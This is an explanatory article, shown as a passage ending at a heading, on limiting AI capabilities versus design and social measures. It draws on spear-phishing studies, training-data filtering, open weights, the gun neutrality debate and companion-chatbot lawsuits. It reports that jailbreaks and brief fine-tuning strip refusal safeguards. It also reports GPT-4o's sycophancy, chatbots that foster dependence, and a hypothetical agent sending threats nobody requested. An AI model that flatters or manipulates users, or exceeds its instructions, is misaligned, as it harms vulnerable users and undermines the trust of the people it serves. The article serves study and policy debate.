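# Whether to address AI risks by limiting capabilities or by changing design and social conditions

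## Where to act between building a model and the harm it does

People who want to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) can do disagree about where to act. Some would limit what AI models can do or who can have them. Others would leave the models' abilities alone and change how products behave, or change the laws, institutions and living conditions that let those abilities cause harm. The argument is much older than AI (its best-known version is about guns), but general-purpose models have made it pressing. These models learn from huge amounts of text and other data and can then write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject, so the same model can draft a polite reminder to a customer or a letter to defraud one.

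A *capability limit* changes which abilities AI models have, or who can get models that have them. A *design measure* is a choice about how a model or product behaves, what it encourages people to do and what it makes hard. A *social measure* changes laws, institutions, defences or living conditions to reduce harm while the available AI stays the same. The distinctions are sometimes unclear, and it then helps to consider one specific harm.

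In phishing, a criminal poses as a bank, a colleague or a supplier and sends a message to get the reader to click a link, give up a password or pay a bill. Spear phishing is the tailored version, in which the criminal first finds out whom the target works with and what they are likely to believe. That research used to be slow, manual work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that does the research and writes the email with no human help, then tested it in a study of 101 participants in four groups. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click, while emails by human experts and fully automated emails each got 54%. With perhaps 25 people in a group, the exact tie means little, but the gap between 12% and 54% is large. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in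 Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a university, in which AI-written emails again did as well as those of communications professionals. Heiding and colleagues used models from 2024, and current ones should write at least as well.

### Five steps from a model to a loss

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps, using spear phishing as an example. The first is *development*: a company builds a model that can write convincing emails. The second is *diffusion*: the model becomes available to users, some of them criminals. In the *use* step, a criminal has the model write messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The *initial harm* occurs if an employee falls for one and the criminal gets into sensitive files. The *impact* is whatever follows. Here, the criminal sells the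 files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and more people die.

Each measure acts just before a step and tries to keep the chain from getting there. The examples below are theirs.

| Step to prevent | What someone could do | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Not build a system that has the ability | Capability limit |
| Diffusion | Offer the model only through the company's servers, and close the accounts of customers who break the terms | Capability limit |
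| Use | Make staff names and contact details harder to collect; threaten credible punishment | Social measure: avoidance |
| Initial harm | Train staff, flag suspect messages, give few people access to sensitive files | Social measure: defence |
| Impact | Keep false documents on the server among the real ones | Social measure: remedy |

*Avoidance* makes a harmful use harder or less worthwhile. *Defence* lowers the chance that the use succeeds if someone attempts it anyway. *Remedy* reduces the damage if it does succeed. Punishment counts as avoidance, even though it comes after the crime, because the threat of it deters future crimes.

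Other writers divide the chain differently. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) has three stages: modify capabilities, mitigate harm, and respond, which includes punishment. It also counts as "capabilities" the things besides AI that an attacker needs, such as the chemicals for a poison. Restricting the sale of those chemicals doesn't change any AI model, so here it counts as a social measure, and Bernardi and colleagues would call it avoidance.

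The distance between use and impact is one reason nobody can say how much AI-written phishing costs. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, lists 191,561 complaints of phishing and spoofing for 2025, with losses of about $216 million. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a business contact and divert a payment, often starts with a phishing email. It drew only 24,768 complaints but led to about $3 billion in losses. The report also lists 22,364 complaints with some link to AI, with losses of $893 million, but that label covers every type of crime, not only phishing. For stolen money, at least, a remedy can be quite direct. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team works from the payment details in complaints and depends on victims reporting quickly.

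Anderljung and Hazell stress that acting late has the advantage of better information. While a company is training a model, nobody can tell whether a persuasive email the model later writes will be used to sell shoes or steal a password. Once the email reaches an inbox, a filter can check who sent it and whether the address only resembles that of a known contact. The drawback is that every later measure has to work against a criminal who already has the tool.

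### Lacking a skill and declining to use it

Developers choose design measures while building a model or the product around it, but the measures take effect when somebody tries to use it, so they don't fit into a single step. The most familiar is refusal training. After a model has learned from its main data, the developer trains it a little further (*fine-tuning*) to decline certain requests, such as writing an email in the name of a firm's payroll office. Bernardi and colleagues group this under development, together with not building the ability at all. The two differ in an important way, because a model trained to refuse still has the ability to write the email.

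*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that stay intact. Users can often bypass the wrapper with a cleverly worded request, known as a *jailbreak*, and anyone who can retrain the model can remove it. Safeguards added after the main training have typically failed within a few hundred steps of retraining. Attempts to make a trained model "unlearn" a subject have not been much more durable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

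A developer can instead keep the relevant material out of the training data so that the model never learns the skill. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology relevant to biological weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data, then attacked the filtered ones by retraining them on the missing biology for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks, and they resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added afterwards. A later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), cites findings that filtering takes orders of magnitude more computation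 to undo.

Filtering training data is a capability limit, while refusal training is a design measure. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested lacked the dangerous knowledge but could still use it when somebody supplied it, say through a search tool. None of the defences they tested stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it text containing that knowledge.

Filtering training data looks close to useless against phishing. A developer can leave out virology, but it is much harder to leave out the politeness, urgency and plausible reasons for writing that make up a phishing email, since marketing emails need them too. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight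 AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely bound up with useful ones. Its example is attack and defence in computer security, and the abilities used in phishing are probably even harder to filter out.

### Who holds the weights

Action at the diffusion step affects who can get a model and in what form. A model's *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send requests through a chat page or an *API*, an interface that lets other software use the model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model on those servers. A company can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, which makes the model *open-weight*. Most open-weight models are not properly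 "open source", though people often call them that, because their developers keep the training data and code private.

A company that hosts a model can log requests, filter inputs and outputs, and close accounts. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that it could combat phishing by investigating customers who consistently produce suspicious emails, since one such email proves little.

None of this works once a company releases a model's weights, because the company cannot see what people do with their copies or recall them. Websites that host models can take a copy down, which will stop many casual users, but a determined user will find one elsewhere. Weights can also leak. Meta's Llama model was on the open internet a week after the company gave researchers access to it.

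The ability to write phishing emails has already spread to open-weight models. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) scored 17,916 emails written by five models, two of them open-weight. GPT-4, a hosted model, was persuasive in over 98% of its emails. Google's open-weight Gemma was persuasive in 96% but credible in only 59%, and Meta's open-weight LLaMA was persuasive in 79% and credible in 57%. The open models were less consistent, but a criminal who sends thousands of emails does not need consistency. The tested models are also not new, and Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Companies can no longer stop criminals from writing phishing emails with AI by limiting access to their own models.

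When an ability has not yet spread, developers have options between keeping a model on their own servers and letting anyone download it. The Chinese developer Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then the company widened access through an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) raises the possibility that developers of closed models could give the public a filtered version and trusted users a fully capable one. Filtering would limit capabilities at development, and restricting access to the full version would limit their diffusion.

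### Four views of where the harm lies

Where people want to act depends a good deal on where they think the harm comes from. One view blames the people who misuse a tool rather than the tool itself, and so favours deterring and punishing them. This view rests on the *neutrality thesis*, the claim that artefacts carry no moral values, whose best-known defenders are gun-rights advocates. Under this approach, the response to phishing is to catch the phisher.

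Many civil-rights campaigners and social scientists attribute the harm to social inequality. They argue that technology hurts people along existing lines of inequality, so society has to change who has money, power and protection. They might point out that no change to a language model would free the trafficking victims described in the FBI report, whom criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia use as forced labour to run long investment scams by text message and dating app.

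Blaming inequality for the harm AI does is different from believing that technology is neutral, though both views locate the root of the trouble outside the model. Many who blame inequality deny that technology is neutral. They think a system reflects the priorities of whoever paid for it, so they may want a particular system rebuilt or scrapped, which someone who believes that tools are neutral has no reason to want.

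Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share some views with both camps but don't fully belong to either. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI a "normal technology", a tool that people can and should keep under control. They think its benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, and that inequality is one of its likely harms. They would rather build *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, than impose drastic limits.

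Designers and human-computer interaction researchers often say that harm comes partly from how a product is designed. A product's maker decides which actions it makes easy and which it makes awkward. For example, one email assistant might ask for some proof that a user represents a bank before writing in the bank's name, while another built on the same model might not.

Anderljung and Hazell argue for limiting some capabilities. They concede that such limits are blunt and nearly always block some good uses along with the bad (the *misuse-use tradeoff*), and that societies mostly deal with crime after the fact. They would still limit capabilities when later measures are not enough, the potential harm is large, and there is a targeted way to do it. They give nuclear weapons as an example of something very hard to defend against once an enemy has it. The case for limits is weaker for phishing,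 where they think the most effective measures may be those that reduce the harm, such as filters that catch fraudulent emails whether a person or a machine wrote them. They would still log requests to hosted models.

These approaches can be combined. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation, which covers avoiding, defending against and remedying harm, as a complement to capability limits. They compare it to how countries cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that comes anyway. Tse and colleagues go further and make the case for limits depend on adaptation. They say a developer considering publishing a model's weights should weigh the model's abilities, where it will run and who might abuse it against what the receiving society can absorb. The same model could then be safe to release into a well-defended society but unsafe to release into a fragile one. This seems right in principle,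 but it requires a way to measure resilience that hardly exists yet. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against harm from AI.

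## Guns and the claim that tools are neutral

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the best-known gun-rights group in the United States, answers calls for gun control with the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." The literal claim is hard to dispute, since a gun in a locked drawer shoots nobody, but the thought behind it is the neutrality thesis. *Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon, 2021) explains the NRA's position as the view that a gun simply carries out an intention its owner already had, so the remedy is to improve people, or at least train them better.

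Most philosophers of technology reject the claim that tools are neutral, but outside philosophy it is close to common sense. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels 2023) quotes Noam Chomsky comparing technology to a hammer, which can be used to build a house or to crush a skull.

### Pitt's challenge

Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, is one of the few academics to defend neutrality with a worked-out argument, which he published in 2014 and built around the gun slogan. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs it like this:

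1. If artefacts hold values in any non-trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values by examining the artefacts.
2. People cannot do that.
3. So artefacts hold no values, or hold them only trivially.

Much depends on Pitt's definition of a value as an endorsement, meaning that a person or group prefers some state of affairs and the preference moves them to act. On this definition, only agents can have values, because only agents prefer things and act on their preferences. Someone who values safety will pay for a stronger bridge, but even a safe bridge has no preferences and therefore no values.

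Pitt then asks his critics to point to the value in the plans of an overpass. If they point to the figure for its height, they have pointed to a distance. The plans contain many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled way to call one of them a human value and the rest measurements. He argues that the values can't be found in the finished overpass either, because it consists of bricks and pavement, which have colours and weights, and values have neither.

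People also see different things in the same object. Pitt gives the example of his university's football stadium. The president might see prestige in it, a player might see a route to a professional career, and the students might see everything that is good about the place. If the stadium holds values, it is hard to say whose they are.

The word "trivially" in the conclusion reflects Pitt's concession that values enter engineering. For example, an engineer considering a cheaper way of casting concrete ceilings has to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, and the answer depends on how much the engineer values safety relative to money. But Pitt says values enter every human decision in this way, so this is not special to technology.

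Pitt also has a moral worry that people who blame a machine can avoid blaming themselves. In his view, machines don't make anybody do anything.

### Low bridges on Long Island

The standard counterexample comes from Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* About two hundred overpasses on the parkways of Long Island, near New York City, are unusually low, with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who directed much of the region's public building from the 1920s on, wanted them low so that twelve-foot buses could not pass. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, would then have trouble reaching Moses's showpiece park at Jones Beach, while white people with cars could drive there.

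The story about Moses's low bridges is at least partly wrong. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, traced the claim about his motive to two interviews in Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, one of them with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for him. Joerges found no earlier source for it. Parkways across the country already barred buses and trucks, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep them off, and people could reach the Long Island beaches by other routes. An article from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a 1937 timetable of daily buses from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach. It also quotes the historian Kenneth Jackson, who says the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design attributed their height to cost.

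The historian Thomas Campanella compared the 20 original overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 from three other parkways of the same period. Clearances averaged 2.73 metres on Moses's road and 2.94, 3.08 and 3.13 metres on the others, according to *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (Braverman, 2017). NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reports that four of Moses's bridges were under eight feet (2.44 metres). His bridges were therefore low for their time, which fits Shapiro's account but also fits a wish to save money. The motive in Shapiro's account is plausible but unproven, and the effect was weaker than the story suggests, since buses went to the beach by other roads.

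This hurts the case against neutrality less than one might expect. Heyndels points out that Pitt says artefacts *cannot* embody values, so one conceivable bridge, built low to keep people out, would refute him even if Moses never built it. But the dispute also helps Pitt, because the bridges have stood for about ninety years where anyone can measure them, and historians still disagree about why they are low. Campanella's figures give only the bridges' heights, so he needed Shapiro's testimony and what historians know of Moses's character to say anything about racism.

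Some of Winner's other examples don't depend on a secret motive. Until disabled Americans organised in the 1970s, the design of buses, buildings and pavements kept many of them out of public life, mostly through neglect. The mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s, saved five to seven dollars a ton but cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only on very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs had gone by the late 1970s. As far as Winner knew, nobody accused the inventors of plotting this.

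Pitt can accept all of these numbers. He might say that the advantage an expensive machine gives rich farmers is a fact about prices and farms, and that people who dislike the result can fight it politically. In *The Author Replies*, an answer to critics of an earlier book, he says that the consequences of technologies had concerned him from the start and that conflicts of values over them belong in the political arena. This is a fair answer, but it leaves the neutrality thesis with very little practical importance. If the design of a harvester helps determine which farms survive, a legislator has good reason to look at the design whether or not it holds any values.

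### Objects that outlast their makers

Miller thinks Pitt's definition settles the question in advance. If a value is an endorsement, no object could ever hold one, and inspecting overpasses could not have shown otherwise. Miller defines a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. Under his test, an artefact embodies a value if it has a function that serves that value, certain physical features are necessary to perform the function well, and nothing else reasonably justifies having those features. His everyday example is the city bench with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down.

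Pitt would presumably object to the part about justification. The bars also serve as armrests and help an old man stand up. Most features have some innocent use, and somebody has to judge whether that use is a *reasonable* justification, so the test again depends on human judgment. Miller's example of the furnaces in the Nazi death camps is harder to answer in this way. They had extra chambers to speed up the work and, unlike ordinary crematoria, did not keep the ashes of different people apart. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for building such furnaces. Pitt could still say that the evil lay in the people who ordered and built them, but his disagreement with Miller would then be only about wording.

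Pitt is right that all decisions involve values, but Miller's main argument is that most decisions are easier to reverse than objects are to change. A legislature can repeal a ban on buses in an afternoon, but raising two hundred bridges so that buses can pass under them would be much harder. The New York subway is full of stairs, and making it accessible to disabled people now would mean digging much of it up. As of 2016, computers from the 1970s that ran on eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the US nuclear arsenal. Values that engineers build into an object can therefore keep having effects after the engineers are dead and society's views have changed.

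Pitt can reply that the bridge has a lasting effect, but that this alone doesn't make its height a value. A boulder that a landslide leaves across a road will also keep buses out for decades, and nobody thinks the boulder embodies prejudice. The bridge differs from the boulder because somebody built it for a purpose.

Heyndels builds his own case on that difference. He agrees that Pitt is wrong but thinks most of Miller's objections fail to show it. For instance, Miller says that values in technology often go unnoticed, but a value can be hard to notice and still be possible to find. Heyndels thinks the mistake is to treat an artefact as merely a physical object. We can learn a hammer's mass and shape from physics, but to tell whether it is a good hammer or a broken one, we have to know what hammers are for.

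Historians can investigate what a thing is for by reading documents and questioning witnesses, as they did with Moses. Heyndels distinguishes the function a designer intended from the functions users add later. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite to kill people, but people have used it for that. A thing can also have functions that nobody intended. In 2009, an HP camera made news because it followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's, which added to an old inequality. A thing most clearly embodies a value when its designer's purpose and most of its actual uses deserve the same moral judgement. Dutch sea dikes embody safety because engineers build them to protect people and they do protect them.

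Pitt can also reasonably reply that the historian finds Moses's intentions in an interview, not in the concrete. If an object's function depends on what people meant and did, then describing its function is largely describing people. Neither side can compel the other to concede, because they disagree about how much of an object's history counts as part of the object.

Heyndels's approach does not clearly settle whether guns are neutral. Designers make some guns for killing soldiers, some for hunting deer and some for target shooting, and owners use the same model of pistol for robbery, self-defence and sport. Heyndels says that critics of the neutrality thesis can accept that some artefacts are neutral, since they need only show that not all of them are. The thesis could therefore be false even if the NRA is right about guns.

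### What a gun makes easy

Tollon, building on work by the philosopher Michael Klenk, turns from designers' intentions to what objects let people do. An *affordance* is an action that an object makes possible or easy for a given user. The term comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that people and animals perceive the world partly in terms of what they can do in it. A desk affords writing to an adult and shelter to an animal. A glass of water affords drinking even when nobody is thirsty, but it attracts a thirsty person more.

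Tollon adds that affordances differ in *force*, since some only invite an action while others come closer to demanding it. An AK-47 and a small handgun both make killing possible, but he calls the AK-47 more demanding because its designers made it as lethal as possible.

That ranking looks doubtful. The FBI's murder figures for 2019 list 6,368 killings with handguns and 364 with rifles of any kind. One of several reasons is surely that a handgun fits in a pocket and is there when an argument starts. Being easy to carry is also an affordance, so the figures count against Tollon's example but not his approach.

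Carrying a gun can also affect two people very differently. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx. Canada felt like a superhero, and he knew that if he kept carrying it he would sooner or later pull the trigger. Santa Clara University's *Time to Re-think a Bad Slogan* accepts that people do the killing but adds that having a gun can shape its owner's habits.

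Pitt can rightly answer that a possible action is not a value and that Canada, as a teenager, still had a choice. But the theory of affordances also predicts that changing what people have within reach will change what some of them do, even though their characters stay the same, and researchers can test this.

### Three claims in one slogan

People who use the slogan in an argument about gun laws are usually making three claims at once:

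- Artefacts hold no values.
- The person who uses a tool is responsible for what they do with it.
- Policy should act on users and leave the tools alone.

Pitt argues for the claims about values and responsibility, while the NRA needs the one about policy. Even if Pitt is right about both, the claim about policy doesn't follow. A thought experiment that Tollon borrows from the philosophers Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn shows why. A terrorist who means to kill ten million people presses a button on a suitcase. They die if the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, but nobody is hurt if it is empty. Peterson and Spahn want to show that a device can change how we judge an action. But in both versions the terrorist has the same intention and is to blame for acting on it. Even if the bomb is free of values, the police should obviously have emptied the suitcase beforehand if they had the chance.

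The claim about policy requires a further premise. One possible premise is that restricting tools prevents little harm because people switch to other tools. Another is that the restriction burdens careful users more than its benefits justify. Many gun owners would add that they have a right to their guns whatever the effects. Figures on deaths are relevant to the claim about switching, but they can't settle whether gun owners have that right.

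Rejecting the claim that tools are neutral doesn't settle policy either. *On Guns and other Devices* describes how the Tokugawa government of Japan collected guns and took control of the gunmakers, apparently because an untrained commoner with a gun could kill a samurai who had practised with the sword since childhood. The rulers understood that guns were not politically neutral, and they restricted them to protect an aristocracy.

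### What happens when the means change

In 1958 the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang, who had studied 588 killings in Philadelphia, suggested that taking away the gun would have prevented few of the shooting deaths, because the killer would have used another weapon. Franklin Zimring tested this idea in *Is Gun Control Likely to Reduce Violent Killings?* (1968) by comparing how often reported knife and gun attacks ended in death, using Chicago police records from 1965 to 1967. He found that 2.4% of 16,518 knife attacks were fatal, compared with 12.2% of 6,350 gun attacks, about five times the rate. Many of the fatal shootings involved a single wound and grew out of a quarrel, which suggests that not all the killers were determined to kill.

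Guns may kill more often than knives because people who really want to kill choose guns, so Zimring also compared guns of different calibres. In a 1972 study, also of Chicago, he found that attacks with a .38-calibre gun killed about twice as often as attacks with a smaller .22, though few people in a street quarrel have chosen their calibre to match their intentions. Anthony Braga and Philip Cook (2018) found the same pattern in Boston shootings from 2010 to 2014. They estimated that the city would have had about 40% fewer gun homicides if every shooter had used a small-calibre gun. None of these studies was a randomised experiment, and some of the gap between guns and knives probably reflects intent, but it is hard to believe that all of it does.

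The best-known evidence on switching comes from suicides in Britain, after a change in the gas supply that was not intended to prevent them. British homes used to burn gas made from coal, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. In 1963, poisoning by this gas accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. The gas industry then moved to cheaper sources, and finally to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains practically no carbon monoxide. Norman Kreitman, in *The Coal Gas Story* (1976), followed suicides by method, age and sex as the supply grew less toxic. Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew (1988) looked at a longer period and reported that suicides in England and Wales fell by 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide was rising in most of Europe.

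Some people did switch methods. David Gunnell and colleagues reanalysed the figures in 2000 and found that a rise in overdoses offset part of the decline in suicides among women and younger men. Medical care also improved over those years, so the change in gas may not explain the whole decline. Still, if everyone had switched methods, the total number of suicides would not have fallen by a third.

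In 2006 the Israeli army stopped letting many soldiers take their rifles home at weekends. Gad Lubin and colleagues (2010) found that suicides among soldiers aged 18 to 21 then fell by 40%, mostly because firearm suicides at weekends fell. The weekday rate did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that soldiers' general state of mind had improved.

Substitution seems limited here because a suicidal crisis often passes and the other means at hand are often less deadly. Most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. Neither reason applies to a patient attacker with money and several effective options, so applying the 35% figure to planned crimes would be a mistake.

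The most careful recent review of research on gun laws is probably the fourth edition of the RAND Corporation's *The Science of Gun Policy* (2024). It covers 18 kinds of US law and counts only studies designed to separate cause from coincidence, for example by comparing states before and after a law changes. The reviewers give their highest rating to the evidence that child-access laws, which penalise owners for leaving guns where children can get them, reduce gun suicides and accidental shootings among young people. They give the same rating to the evidence that stand-your-ground laws, which let people shoot in self-defence without first trying to retreat, increase gun homicides. They found the evidence inconclusive on whether bans on assault weapons reduce homicides overall, as they did for many other pairs of laws and outcomes. These laws may still have effects, because "inconclusive"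 means only that good studies are scarce or conflict.

Child-access laws fit poorly with the claim that tools are neutral, because they impose a duty on the owner but work by keeping the gun away from someone else. Stand-your-ground laws change only what people may do with guns, not the guns themselves, and more people die. Gun-rights advocates are therefore right that rules for users matter a great deal, though many of them support this particular rule. The evidence does not support the stronger idea that the tool makes no difference.

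### From guns to models

The argument about the slogan mostly applies to AI too. Someone can believe that a language model has no values, and that a criminal who uses one is fully to blame, and still want to limit the model. As with guns, whether a limit would help depends on what the criminal would do without the model. Researchers use the term *uplift* for how much better someone does at a harmful task with an AI model than with the other means available. A limit is unlikely to help much against phishing, because skilled people write equally good emails and criminals can already download capable models.

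The figures from Chicago and Britain do not apply directly to AI, partly because software spreads more easily than guns. According to *On Guns and other Devices*, a good rifle cost about $40 in the 1860s, many months' pay for an unskilled worker, while a far more powerful AK-47 costs $30 in African war zones today. Guns took more than a century to get that cheap, and somebody still has to make and ship each one. Copying a model's weights costs little more than the download. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, but people can rent it.

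A model that stays on its developer's servers is more like the British gas supply. The gas industry could change the gas in every stove without asking the people who used it, and a company can change a hosted model for all its users at once. Published weights are more like guns already in people's homes, except that anyone who has the weights can copy them.

Models also differ from guns in that they can refuse requests, whereas a pistol fires for the robber and the shopkeeper alike. Refusal training gives developers options between selling to everybody and selling to nobody, at least until somebody who holds the weights undoes it. This slightly changes Pitt's challenge. Nobody can point to a single weight that represents a model's honesty, just as nobody can point to the racism in a blueprint, but anyone can give the model a thousand requests and see which ones it refuses. Pitt could reply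 that the values behind these refusals belong to the developer rather than the model, and he might be right, but they would still affect what a user can do.

Unlike guns, AI agents (models that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) act on instructions. If a company tells an agent to collect its overdue bills, the agent might start sending threats that nobody at the company asked for or read. The company is still responsible for having set the agent to work, but "people kill people" assumes that a person chose the harmful act, and nobody at the company chose the threats.

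## Companion chatbots: harm from the way a product is designed

AI companies choose how warm their chatbots sound and whether they ever suggest stopping for the night, even though nobody chooses the individual replies. These choices matter most for *companion chatbots*, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell products designed for this purpose. On Character.AI, users talk to "Characters", mostly created by other users, that play anyone from a fantasy queen to a therapist. Other people use a general assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT in the same way.

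Parents and state governments now blame some companion chatbots for delusions, dependence and deaths. They mostly fault the products' design, and think a chatbot built on much the same model could have avoided the harm if it had behaved differently.

### Building a product around values

*Value sensitive design* is a method for finding out which values a technology affects and building it to respect them. Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington developed it from the 1990s on. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, divides the work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, which designers repeat as they learn more. A company could apply the method to a chatbot that keeps lonely users talking for hours.

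In the conceptual investigation, the designers work out whom the product affects and what is at stake for them. The user is a direct stakeholder, while a friend the user stops calling is an indirect stakeholder, affected without ever opening the app. The designers also have to define terms such as "companionship", which could mean feeling less alone tonight or having people who would notice if you fell ill. A chatbot can provide the first without the second, and a company that doesn't distinguish them will probably measure only the first, because it is easier to measure.

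The empirical investigation examines how the product affects people. Designers might interview users and their families, or follow users for some months to see whether they go out less. They can learn little from the length of a conversation, since a person may talk for four hours because it helps or because they can't stop. Friedman's group had a similar problem when they installed large screens in windowless offices to show a live view of the outdoors. The workers liked the screens, but in a later experiment, Peter Kahn and colleagues (2008) found that people's heart rates recovered from mild stress faster beside a real window than beside a screen, which did no better than a blank wall.

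In the technical investigation, designers examine how particular features help or hurt the values they have identified, and build alternatives. A chatbot's memory of past conversations makes its advice more relevant but can make the chatbot harder to leave. The company could try a version that forgets intimate details, or one that encourages users to tell a friend what they just typed. It would then need more empirical work to test these versions on people.

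OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, shows what happens without the conceptual part. The company measured what users liked but didn't ask carefully enough whether it was good for them. The training signal was based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new version flattered people and agreed with almost anything, a fault that researchers call *sycophancy*. By OpenAI's account, users in a trial had liked the new version, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company released it anyway and withdrew it within days.

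### The lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with Character.AI chatbots, mostly ones based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (the app's developer), its founders and Google. She blamed design features that made the chatbots seem human, such as typed stutters, "Uhm"s and claims to be real people. She objected that the app didn't confirm users' ages or let them report problems or exclude indecent content. In written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also criticized the product's memory, which she said "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

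Sewell's parents had seen that something was wrong. They took him to a therapist and later took away his phone. The therapist didn't know about the app and thought the problem was social media.

The company argued that the chatbot's output was speech, which users had a constitutional right to receive. It also argued that its app was a service, so the law on defective products didn't apply, and that it had owed Sewell no duty of care. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the missing age check, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it.

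The ruling was less of a victory than some headlines suggested. The Dispatch notes that a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether she could then win. The parties later settled, so no jury tested the allegations. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer.

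Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, blame the product's memory, human-like manner, sycophancy, constant availability and tendency to prompt users to continue. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). They also say OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations.

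OpenAI denies causing Adam's death. In its formal answer of November 2025, it argued that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years, that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. That last figure can also be used against the company, because a well-designed product should probably have done something else if the first fifty referrals didn't work.

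In early 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco grouped the Raine case with about a dozen others against OpenAI and paused them until the courts assigned a trial judge. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases in all, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more suits from October, which the organisation behind them expects to join the group.

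On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts, as Florida had done in June. They rely mainly on consumer protection law and accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways to manipulate users and make them dependent. The states also object to guardrails that are easy to get around and to the collection of children's data without proper consent.

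OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) mentions ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter guardrails that the company introduced in August.

The state cases have barely started. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want courts to order OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works and to pay penalties and damages. Although the dispute is about design, some states also want a capability limit, which would restrict the development of self-improving models until developers can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. The states have one advantage over the Raines, because they can show that OpenAI deceived consumers without having to prove that ChatGPT caused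 any particular death. But a company can partly correct a deception by advertising more honestly, without changing the product.

### What counts as a defective design

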